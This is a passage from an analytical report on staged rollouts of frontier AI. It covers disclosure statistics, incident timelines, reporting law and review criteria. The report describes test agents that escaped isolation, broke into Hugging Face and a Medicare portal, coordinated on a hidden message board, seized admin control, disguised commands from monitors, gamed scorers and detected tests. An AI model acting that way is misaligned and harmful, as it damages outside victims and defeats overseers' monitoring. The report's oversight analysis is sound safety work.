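**Disclosure rules make Chinese firms an awkward baseline.** Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. The method compares changes, so a constant rule wouldn't affect the estimate, but a tighter one after April 2026 would have held down Chinese disclosures and inflated it. Mosk finds no sign of this. Monthly CVEs that Chinese vendors issued themselves rose from 46 to 62, and those from independent issuers, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, rose from 99 to 123. Neither figure includes flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

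VulDB, an independent issuer, published 172 CVEs for Chinese products in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. This drop exaggerates the gap between the groups in early summer. It has little effect over the full six months, when VulDB averaged 74 a month, compared with 70 before the launch.

The comparison firms' small size is a bigger problem. The average Chinese firm published 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, and many of the 267 publish none in a typical month. These firms barely move the comparison group's average, so the main regression is close to a plain before-and-after comparison of the Glasswing firms. Restricting the group to 27 larger, named Chinese technology firms lowers the estimated increase from about 120% to about 90%.

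The strongest evidence against the claim that access caused the whole rise is who found the flaws. Flaws that vendors credit to their own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, as one would expect if the model was working. But reports from outside rose more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54, and the finder is unknown for the rest. Some of the outsiders were probably Anthropic's own researchers or teams at other partners. However, reports from individuals with no known affiliation also rose, from 11 to 33. Almost none of these individuals can have had Mythos Preview, and their reports account for about a quarter of the total rise.

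### Other models and a general rise in reports

Those people could use the public AI models, which were improving at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. These models were weaker than Mythos Preview, but not drastically so. Mosk cites an academic test with 898 real flaws, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

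The partners also used other models. *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) describes how Palo Alto Networks scanned over 130 products after testing Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for vetted security teams. The company published 26 CVEs in its May update; it usually publishes fewer than five a month. It found that different models caught different flaws and recommends using several, so no one can attribute the 26 CVEs to a single model. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits 16 Windows CVEs to the company's own scanning system, which combines several unnamed models. All of these CVEs count towards the effect of Glasswing in Mosk's data.

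Vulnerability reports also rose at many organizations that were not launch partners. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found in May that CVEs for the year so far were up 132% at the hardware maker HPE and 114% at the network company F5. CVEs that GitHub issues for open-source projects were up 476%, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them. Garrity thinks AI tools are the most likely reason but says not every increase can be traced to them.

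The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) tracks flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large technology organisations. These organisations published about 1,550 such flaws in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI earlier put the June figure at more than 3.5 times the record. The multiple is now just over three because later changes to severity ratings raised the old record from about 440 to roughly 490.

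These totals confirm that the rise was large and continued into the summer, but they have no comparison group. The 21 in Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) are 17 vendors and four open-source projects, and they include launch partners such as Microsoft and Google as well as Oracle, SAP and Samsung, which weren't launch partners. Epoch AI also cautions that people may simply have become more interested in looking for bugs.

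Oracle shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In Mosk's data it published 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September, more than Google or Microsoft. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations that joined Glasswing in the June expansion, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle was one of them. If it was, its jump is further evidence that access works; if it wasn't, a large firm can get the same result with other tools.

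This is why the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, stops in May. Those firms could use the public American models, so comparing them with the partners comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. The multiplier is 1.40, with a range from about 0.95 to 2.07. Much of the drop from 2.19 probably comes from the shorter window. Against Chinese firms, the monthly estimates of β also started low, at 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access, and later rose as high as 1.06.

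The group of 26 isn't made up entirely of firms without access either. It includes Cloudflare, and by 22 May Anthropic had published Cloudflare's results with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare issues about one CVE a month, so including it makes little difference by itself. But if the group also includes any of the unnamed organisations that had access from the launch, the comparison will understate the effect of access.

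Mosk's remaining check adds a term for the period from February, when Opus 4.6 came out. With that term included, the estimated multiplier is 1.57 for the period and 1.63 for access to Mythos Preview. The second figure is probably too low, because the February term also captures the effect of Mythos Preview's early use in March.

The partners' disclosures rose substantially, and access to American AI models very likely contributed. In the two estimates designed most specifically to isolate the effect of Mythos Preview, its multiplier is closer to 1.5 than to 2.2, but both estimates are imprecise.

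### Quick repairs and a long queue

A large number of new flaws could have slowed repairs. Mosk checks this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. After the launch, Glasswing firms took about 28% less time to fix flaws than expected from other vendors' repair times. The 95% range runs from much faster to about 13% slower, so the data rule out a large slowdown but do not establish an improvement.

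Linux distributions, which package other people's software and pass on the fixes, also kept shipping fixes quickly. Their median time to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software stayed at one day. The share of these flaws they fixed within 90 days fell by 4.5 percentage points from 83%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is compatible with no change.

This can be true even though Anthropic's open-source records show that maintainers had patched about 12% of reported flaws by November. Part of the reason is that the Glasswing firms mostly repair their own products with paid staff, while much of the code in those records depends on volunteers.

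The two sources also differ in whether they count unfixed flaws. Suppose a team used to receive and fix 10 flaws a month, taking 20 days to fix each. It now receives 100 a month and fixes 10, still taking 20 days for each, which leaves 90 unfixed. If flaws become public only after a fix, the public record still shows 10 flaws and a 20-day repair time, while a ledger of reports shows a 10% repair rate. Mosk's measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed or disclosed, so a growing backlog of undisclosed, unfixed flaws wouldn't appear in them.

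Mosk suspects that such a queue exists. The main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or 2,800 in six months, while Anthropic claimed that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found after little more than one month. The queue may be long, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure it, because they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure covers about 50 partners and counts flaws instead of CVEs. According to Klarich, the 26 CVEs from Palo Alto Networks covered 75 separate issues. At that ratio, 10,000 flaws would correspond to about 3,500 CVEs. Vendors also often fix flaws in their own cloud services without issuing a CVE.

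As with Anthropic's dashboard, none of these records show when users installed a fix.

### Where outside researchers went

When Microsoft's staff get a much better tool for finding flaws, independent researchers who earn bounties by searching Microsoft's code have fewer easy flaws left to find. Mosk follows 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and compares them by how much of their 2024 work was on Glasswing firms' products.

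After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than expected, based on researchers with no such history (−0.832, standard error 0.387). They reported about 2.4 times as many flaws as expected in the products of other non-Chinese firms (0.891, standard error 0.398). Their chance of being active in a given month didn't change. They seem to have moved to code where they faced less competition, and few seem to have given up.

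The 57% is only a relative figure. Outsiders as a whole reported three times as many flaws to Glasswing firms as before, and most of the extra reports came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. Newcomers as well as the vendors' own teams therefore displaced established specialists, and newcomers with public AI tools may have contributed as much to this as Mythos Preview.

Part of the fall may also have started earlier. Researchers selected because they had a busy 2024 will tend to report less later regardless. To reduce this problem, Mosk leaves a gap between choosing the researchers and measuring the effect, but the specialists' reports on Glasswing code were already declining gradually during 2025.

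The move could help firms outside Glasswing because experienced people are now searching their code. It also brings those firms more reports, and the study doesn't measure whether they could handle them.

Mosk measures a widening gap in disclosures between the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms that Anthropic excludes, and calls it an asymmetry in software security. This fits the concern about excluded defenders, but the gap widened because the Glasswing firms sped up their disclosures. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products also rose, from 157 to 193 a month, and the number of independent researchers credited on them rose from 50 to 57. These figures don't show that Chinese software became less safe.

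### Whether attacks fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.92 percentage points (standard error 0.44) relative to Chinese firms. This drop is about 65% of the pre-launch share and seems like a success for defenders.

The lower share of exploited flaws is not evidence that attacks became rarer, because the increase in disclosures could explain it. If access had no effect on the number of flaws attackers exploit, 2.19 times as many disclosures would still reduce the share from 1.42% to 0.65%, a fall of 54%, or 0.77 points. The remaining 0.15 points of the actual fall is about a third of one standard error. The Poisson multiplier of 3.11 is arguably better here, because this regression gives equal weight to each flaw instead of each firm. It implies a fall of 68%, slightly more than the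 actual one.

Mosk agrees about the cause and calls the fall in the share suggestive. The number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The estimate for exploitation within three months is −0.413, with a standard error of 0.375, so the true change could be anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks is correct for exploitation within two or three months but not within one month. The one-month estimate is 0.100 with a standard error of 0.445, and its range extends to 2.6 times. The counts also cover only flaws published by May, so "after the launch" means two months of disclosures.

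Publishing many more flaws doesn't seem to have given attackers many more successes, at least in the short run. The new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation, and public exploit code for them grew roughly in line with disclosures. The Glasswing firms' total disclosures had risen by at least two thirds in this comparison. If attackers had used the extra flaws at the old rate, exploitation would have risen by as much, which the three-month estimate rules out.

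**A fall in zero-days would be the best evidence that defenders had a head start.** If defenders find flaws first, attackers should already be exploiting fewer of them when they are published. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

The zero-day share is also misleading here, for another reason. People often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code usually has no known attack. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the share even if attackers don't change their behavior. The number of zero-days would settle the question, but it didn't change detectably (−0.347, standard error 0.488). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 73% fall to an 84% rise.

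Six months may be too soon to see an effect, because attackers were probably still using mostly zero-days they had developed before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four exploited zero-days a month, or about eight in April and May. If access had halved the rate, we would expect about four, but even with no change in the rate, four or fewer would occur by chance about one time in ten.

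Differences in detection make the comparison less certain. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation is 175 days for Chinese products and zero for Glasswing firms' products. In the main window, only eight Chinese flaws had known exploitation within three months, so the Chinese comparison rests on very few cases. Some Glasswing firms also detect attacks themselves. If they got better at it after April, the recorded number of attacks could stay level while the real number fell. The pattern is similar in the US government's catalogue alone, which depends less on any one company.

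The paper's abstract concludes that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true in the narrow sense that nobody was known to be exploiting most of the added flaws, but it is unknown whether attackers would ever have exploited them. Of the flaws that Glasswing firms published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had exploited 2.4% by late October 2026. The earlier estimate of 46 to 55 pre-empted flaws assumed a rate of 5–6%. At 2.4%, the same calculation gives about 22, although that rate will rise as attackers get more time.

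### Which objective this evidence addresses

Mosk's study is relevant to the objective of giving defenders a head start. It provides good evidence on finding flaws, and weaker evidence on fixing them, at 13 of the world's best-resourced organisations. It doesn't cover the roughly 150 organisations that joined as a group in June. It also doesn't test whether Anthropic's safeguards would hold up among ordinary users, which matters for a rollout that aims to limit harm.

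The comparison also doesn't show whether withholding Mythos Preview from the public prevented attacks. The public couldn't get the model during these months, which could have protected Glasswing firms and Chinese firms alike. If withholding it reduced exploitation of Microsoft's and Huawei's products equally, the month effect would absorb the reduction, and the data would be compatible with thousands of prevented attacks or with none.

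A better test will be possible once attackers have a comparable model. If the head start worked, attackers should find fewer usable flaws in products that partners searched and repaired than in similar products that nobody searched with such a model. The test requires a list of which products the partners searched and when, which only Anthropic and its partners have.

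## What incidents reveal about a rollout

A single incident can establish that a particular safeguard failed, how it failed, and how long the developer took to notice, but not how often such failures happen. A rollout with no known incidents isn't necessarily safe, because it's possible that nobody has looked for them.

In three cases from 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) got into outside organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI was running the agents in two cases and Anthropic in the third. All three happened during internal training or testing, and the agents lacked the full safeguards of the companies' public products. The cases are therefore direct evidence about the internal stage of a rollout but only indirect evidence about general release.

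### Three breaches during testing

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few of its staff used with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from the internet. According to its technical report, they escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's network led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

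The Medicare case began with an ordinary research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents released in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC), an internal OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

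The third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six test runs in which Claude models got into the production systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, the test's fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data.

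| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach (2026) | 11–13 July | 18 June (UTC) | From April |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July (reached two of three) |
| Developer's public account | 21 July | 28 September | 30 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |

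TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the Medicare delay at 84 days, but that count uses the UTC date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29.

### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring was worse than the nine days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and the company's recognition of it suggest. On 12 May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages in a shared software store. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network through the store. The on-call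 staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The time from the first signal to a decision that contains the problem is a more useful measure than the time to the first alert. OpenAI would get an excellent score on time to first alert, because its tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but that score would miss the failure of its escalation process.

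No alarm led anyone to the other two breaches at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past runs that it started after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic started its own review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and Services Australia began investigating only after it read OpenAI's email. If Hugging Face had missed its breach or kept quiet, the other two might still be unknown.

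So the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard people have looked. On 22 July, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that it knew of no such breaches in its evaluations, even though all three had already happened. Its staff found them within two days of starting to search.

### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers but not the agents' instructions. OpenAI had the instructions, the agents' written reasoning and the logs from its own network. The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing their evidence. Either could have investigated for much longer without the other's evidence.

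OpenAI then let in two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research for six days in late July and August. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

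OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers wouldn't help much. OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

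OpenAI and METR also differ in what they found about the records themselves. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The two findings may refer to different records. Anyone who plans to judge an internal stage from transcripts needs to know which records an agent can falsify.

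METR's independence had limits, most of which it discloses. OpenAI set the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they say were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that wanting developers to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

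The most serious gap for judging a rollout is that METR's remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes. The most important question in the case is probably why the 27 June alert didn't stop the run, and only OpenAI has answered it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned countermeasures address the cause, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI did some of this tracing and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of their environment, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

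No outside investigation of comparable depth covers the other two cases. When Anthropic published, it was discussing a review with METR. In the Medicare case, the developer's account changed within weeks. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early findings are still useful, but an evaluator should treat "no evidence of" as provisional until the investigation is complete.

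### Why these cases don't give a rate

The 700 attacking agents didn't decide independently. One agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others found it and joined in. If that agent had given up, there might have been no attack at all. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a few percent of them at most, but that percentage is a poor estimate of how likely an attack is. Statistically, the 700 are closer to one event than to 700, and one event is too little data to estimate a rate precisely, even when the number of opportunities, n, is known. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end.

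Anthropic's figures have a clear denominator, but they can't be used to predict how often breaches would occur in ordinary customer use, such as help with spreadsheets. The company's staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of these involved breaches, a rate of about 4 per 100,000. Four of the six shared one cause, the coincidence of names, and most of the runs were exercises that told Claude to attack something, with the public safeguards off.

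The cases also don't show how different models compare. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this pattern but warns that it comes from three isolated incidents in different scenarios. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that two companies' disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern.

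Both developers say their public safeguards would have made a difference. OpenAI supports this with preliminary experiments, in which the setup and instructions of its public coding product cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. That is a large reduction, but 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent started the message board. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour but reports no test of this claim.

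The cases show that a model with only a handful of users can still do a lot of harm, which contradicts one assumption behind staged rollouts. The research model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack had very few users, all of them at OpenAI. Its agents still reached outside companies, because the number of users did not limit how many agents were running or what those agents could reach.

### How long a stage needs to last

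Agents first took administrator control of OpenAI's software store on 26 June, the day the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 began, and responders discovered this four days before the preview ended. The attack on Hugging Face started two days after the public release, and OpenAI recognised its own part in it eleven days after the release. The people deciding on the release therefore lacked information they would surely have wanted. This doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, since an unreleased model did most of the damage and the GPT-5.6 agents involved had reduced safeguards.

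Suppose incidents happen at a steady pace throughout a stage of T days and the developer recognises each one D days later. By the end of the stage, the developer knows about a share 1 − D/T of them, or none if D is longer than T. The table applies this formula to the delays from the three cases. For Anthropic it uses 85 days, the shortest possible delay for an incident in April that staff identified on 24 July.

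| Detection delay | Share known after 13 days | After 90 days | After 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Hugging Face) | 31% | 90% | 97% |
| 54 days (Medicare) | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 85 days (Anthropic, earliest) | 0% | 6% | 69% |

A stage shorter than the usual detection delay can end before anyone knows about its failures. If a 13-day preview had no known incidents, evaluators could not tell from that whether there had been no breaches or several like the Medicare one.

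Outsiders are worse off because they also have to wait for disclosure. If disclosure took 83 days, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did, a government reviewing a 90-day stage would know of only about 8% of such incidents by the end of the stage.

The delay also weakens the evidence from a stage with no detected failures. If a 90-day stage has 100,000 evenly spread uses and detection takes 54 days, only failures from the first 36 days would be detected by the end of the stage. Those days cover 40,000 uses, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 to 7.5 per 100,000.

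Three cases are too few to set a standard delay, and they are biased in both directions. They include only breaches that someone eventually found, so the true delays may be longer. But the two longest delays come from old runs that nobody was monitoring closely, and better monitoring should shorten such delays. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

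Instead of keeping every stage closed for nine months, developers can stop adding users at the end of a stage and wait one detection delay before deciding, or they can shorten the delay itself. Cutting it from 54 days to five would raise the share of incidents known at the end of a 90-day stage from 40% to 94%. Both options require measuring the delay first, and planting incidents is one way to do that without waiting for a real breach.

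### What the law requires developers to report

Two sets of rules put deadlines on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025 and binds only its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
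|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
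| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, longer than any of these deadlines. But the breach may fall outside both sets of rules, so OpenAI didn't necessarily break either.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show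 materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to disguise their commands might qualify. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't, because it involved no known injury or deception of OpenAI.

The EU Code fits break-ins better because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the duties it implements apply to models on the European market, and it is doubtful at best that they cover a research model the company never intends to release. The model behind the Medicare breach and the main model behind the Hugging Face attack were both research models of this kind.

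Under both sets of rules, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report months after the incident. Neither set requires the developer to tell the victim, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Near misses such as the alert of 27 June would help an evaluator most, but they usually go unreported. An exit criterion for a stage could fill some of these gaps by requiring the developer to tell any affected organisation within a few days and to log near misses for the reviewers.

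### Withdrawing a model and restoring it

In June, a government directive about a reported bypass of safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made Anthropic take both models offline. Security experts disputed how much the bypass mattered, and access later resumed.

Unlike the three breaches, a bypass can be a demonstration with no victim. A single demonstration can prove that a safeguard is breakable. Experts who accept that proof can still disagree about how much it matters, which depends on what the bypass lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before.

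Comparing the model with other available tools could settle much of such a dispute. Suppose testers using the bypass complete 40 of 50 listed attack tasks. If a rival's public model completes 38 of them without any bypass, taking the first model offline protects almost nobody. But if the best available alternative completes five, the case for withdrawal is strong, particularly when the method is already circulating and the developer can't block it quickly. Evidence that criminals have used the bypass would strengthen the case further, but a government shouldn't wait for it. A reproducible bypass that gives a large advantage over other tools is enough to justify a pause of a few days, because the pause would do far less harm than a serious attack.

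Withdrawing the version for vetted users needs separate evidence. If Mythos 5 was Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as in Anthropic's later releases, its main protection was user vetting. A stolen account or a dishonest partner would then be a good reason to cut off a hospital's security team, but a trick that defeats Fable 5's classifiers would be little reason to do so. A rollout like Glasswing should also consider the harm of cutting off defenders, who stop finding and fixing flaws while the model is offline.

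Before restoring access, the developer should confirm that the original bypass no longer works. Attackers will try variations, so people who didn't write the fix should try them too, for a number of hours that the developer and government agree on in advance. The developer should also search its logs for earlier uses of the bypass and check that the repaired safeguard hasn't started blocking ordinary security work.

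Restored access isn't evidence that any of this happened. A government might lift an order because the developer fixed the problem, because experts persuaded officials that it was minor, or because customers complained.

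## Tests and reviews before access is widened

Developers could remove that uncertainty by publishing a decision, with reasons, each time they let more people use a model. They can do this through periodic assessments. On a date chosen in advance, the developer compares each measure with its baseline and exit criterion, decides whether to widen, hold, narrow or withdraw access, and publishes why. OpenAI and Anthropic both run reviews with some of these features, but neither has published criteria precise enough for an outsider to predict the decision.

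### How a periodic assessment works

Suppose a developer previews a model with 200 organisations for 90 days, and drills show that the developer's staff take up to ten days to recognise an incident. The developer adds no users after day 90 and holds the review on day 100, so that staff have time to recognise incidents from the last days of the stage. Some events should bring the review forward, such as a serious incident, a change to the model or its safeguards, or a rival's release of a comparable model.

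The developer has to write the criteria before the stage begins. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management standards follow this order. An organisation sets its criteria, assesses the risk, compares it with the criteria, and assesses it again after each attempt to reduce it. If the risk is still too high, the organisation withholds the product or recalls it.

The table gives sample criteria for the 90-day preview. All the numbers are illustrative.

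| Measure | Baseline | Widen | Hold | Narrow | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed attack tasks that outside testers complete in 500 hours, out of 50 | 40 with safeguards off | 0 | 1–2 | 3–9 | 10 or more |
| Ordinary security requests that the model wrongly refuses | 3% for the previous public model | Under 2% | 2% or more | n/a | n/a |
| Planted incidents that monitors catch, out of 60 | 48 at the last review | 57 or more | 45–56 | Under 45 | n/a |
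| Time from first alert to containment in the slowest drill | 20 hours at the last review | Under 4 hours | 4–24 hours | Over 24 hours | n/a |
| Serious incidents | None during internal use | None | One suspected, still under investigation | One confirmed, with a known cause that staff have blocked | One confirmed, with an unknown cause or continuing harm |

The most restrictive result determines the decision, and a missing result counts as a hold. Suppose the testers complete no tasks, wrongful refusals are at 1.5%, the slowest drill takes three hours and there are no known incidents, but the monitors catch only 50 of the 60 planted cases. The decision is to hold, even though the other four measures passed. The absence of known incidents is also less reassuring, because monitors that miss a sixth of planted cases may have missed real incidents.

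The developer can then improve the monitors and plant 60 new incidents, up to a number of retries that it fixed in advance.

Narrowing access is useful when one function or group of users causes most of the risk. For example, a developer could switch off the model's ability to run attacks on live systems but let security teams keep using it to read code.

The published reason should give the value of every measure, the versions of the model and safeguards under review, the decision and the date of the next review. It should also include any recommendation from advisers that differed from the decision. The developer can leave out details that would help attackers, such as a prompt that still defeats the safeguards.

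Criteria written months earlier may turn out to be wrong. Testers may discover that one of the 50 attack tasks is harmless, or a new kind of misuse may appear that the table doesn't cover. The developer therefore needs some freedom to depart from the table. It should be able to restrict access at any time, but if it wants to widen access despite a failed criterion, it should publish the failure and explain why the criterion no longer makes sense.

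A rollout meant to give defenders a head start needs different measures. Holding access at its current level isn't a safe default in this case, because known flaws stay unpatched while rivals catch up. If slow installation is the main obstacle, the best decision may be to keep the same partners and put more effort into installing fixes. The table for this kind of rollout should therefore cover where effort goes as well as who gets access.

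### What controlled tests add

During a preview with honest partners, a system may never face a determined attacker or an unusual fault. Controlled tests let a developer create those conditions on purpose. There are several kinds of controlled test, and people often use a result from one kind to answer a question that another kind is designed to answer.

A capability test measures what a model can do when unrestricted. Testers usually switch off the safeguards because a refusal would hide the model's ability. A safeguard test measures whether someone can get harmful help from the version that customers will use. A behaviour test measures what the model does when no one has made a harmful request, such as whether it stays within the permissions a user gave it.

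In the sample table, testers complete 40 of 50 attack tasks with the safeguards off. If they complete two with the safeguards on, the second result describes the deployed system. The first shows how much the developer relies on its safeguards, and how capable the model would be at these tasks if a thief copied its weights.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published test results on Mythos Preview and Astra. Anyone who cites such results for or against wider access should first check which version the testers had and which safeguards were running.

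OpenAI uses capability tests mainly to decide how strong the safeguards must be. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level can't be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity therefore raised the standard for its safeguards but didn't rule out a release.

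Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, shows how to combine evidence about behaviour and safeguards. It covers the risk that the model does serious harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping Anthropic's control. Anthropic first estimates how likely the model is to attempt such an action, using audits, a pilot of internal use and training records. It then estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security.

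If a model attempted a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and the controls stopped 90% of attempts, one task in 100,000 would end in harm. This assumes the model isn't unusually good at evading the controls when it attempts harm. Anthropic gives no such figures. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models", so readers can't tell how much higher the risk is, or how high it would have to be to stop a release.

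The same document also describes weaknesses. Anthropic checked its training environments for tasks that might reward bad behaviour, and fixed many problems but missed some. It hasn't measured how effective the check is. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but warned that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

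Anthropic left risks from external use out of this assessment because the model wasn't generally available. That is a notable omission for a staged rollout, since around 50 organisations had access. Their use may well have been low-risk, but an evaluator would want to see the argument for that.

Tests can miss faults that ordinary use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that evaluations had not caught before deployment, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Each stage of a rollout can improve the tests for the next if somebody records the failures.

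A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block progress. Without such a check, a good score on a behaviour test could mean that the model usually behaves well or only that it detected the test.

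### OpenAI's reviews between stages

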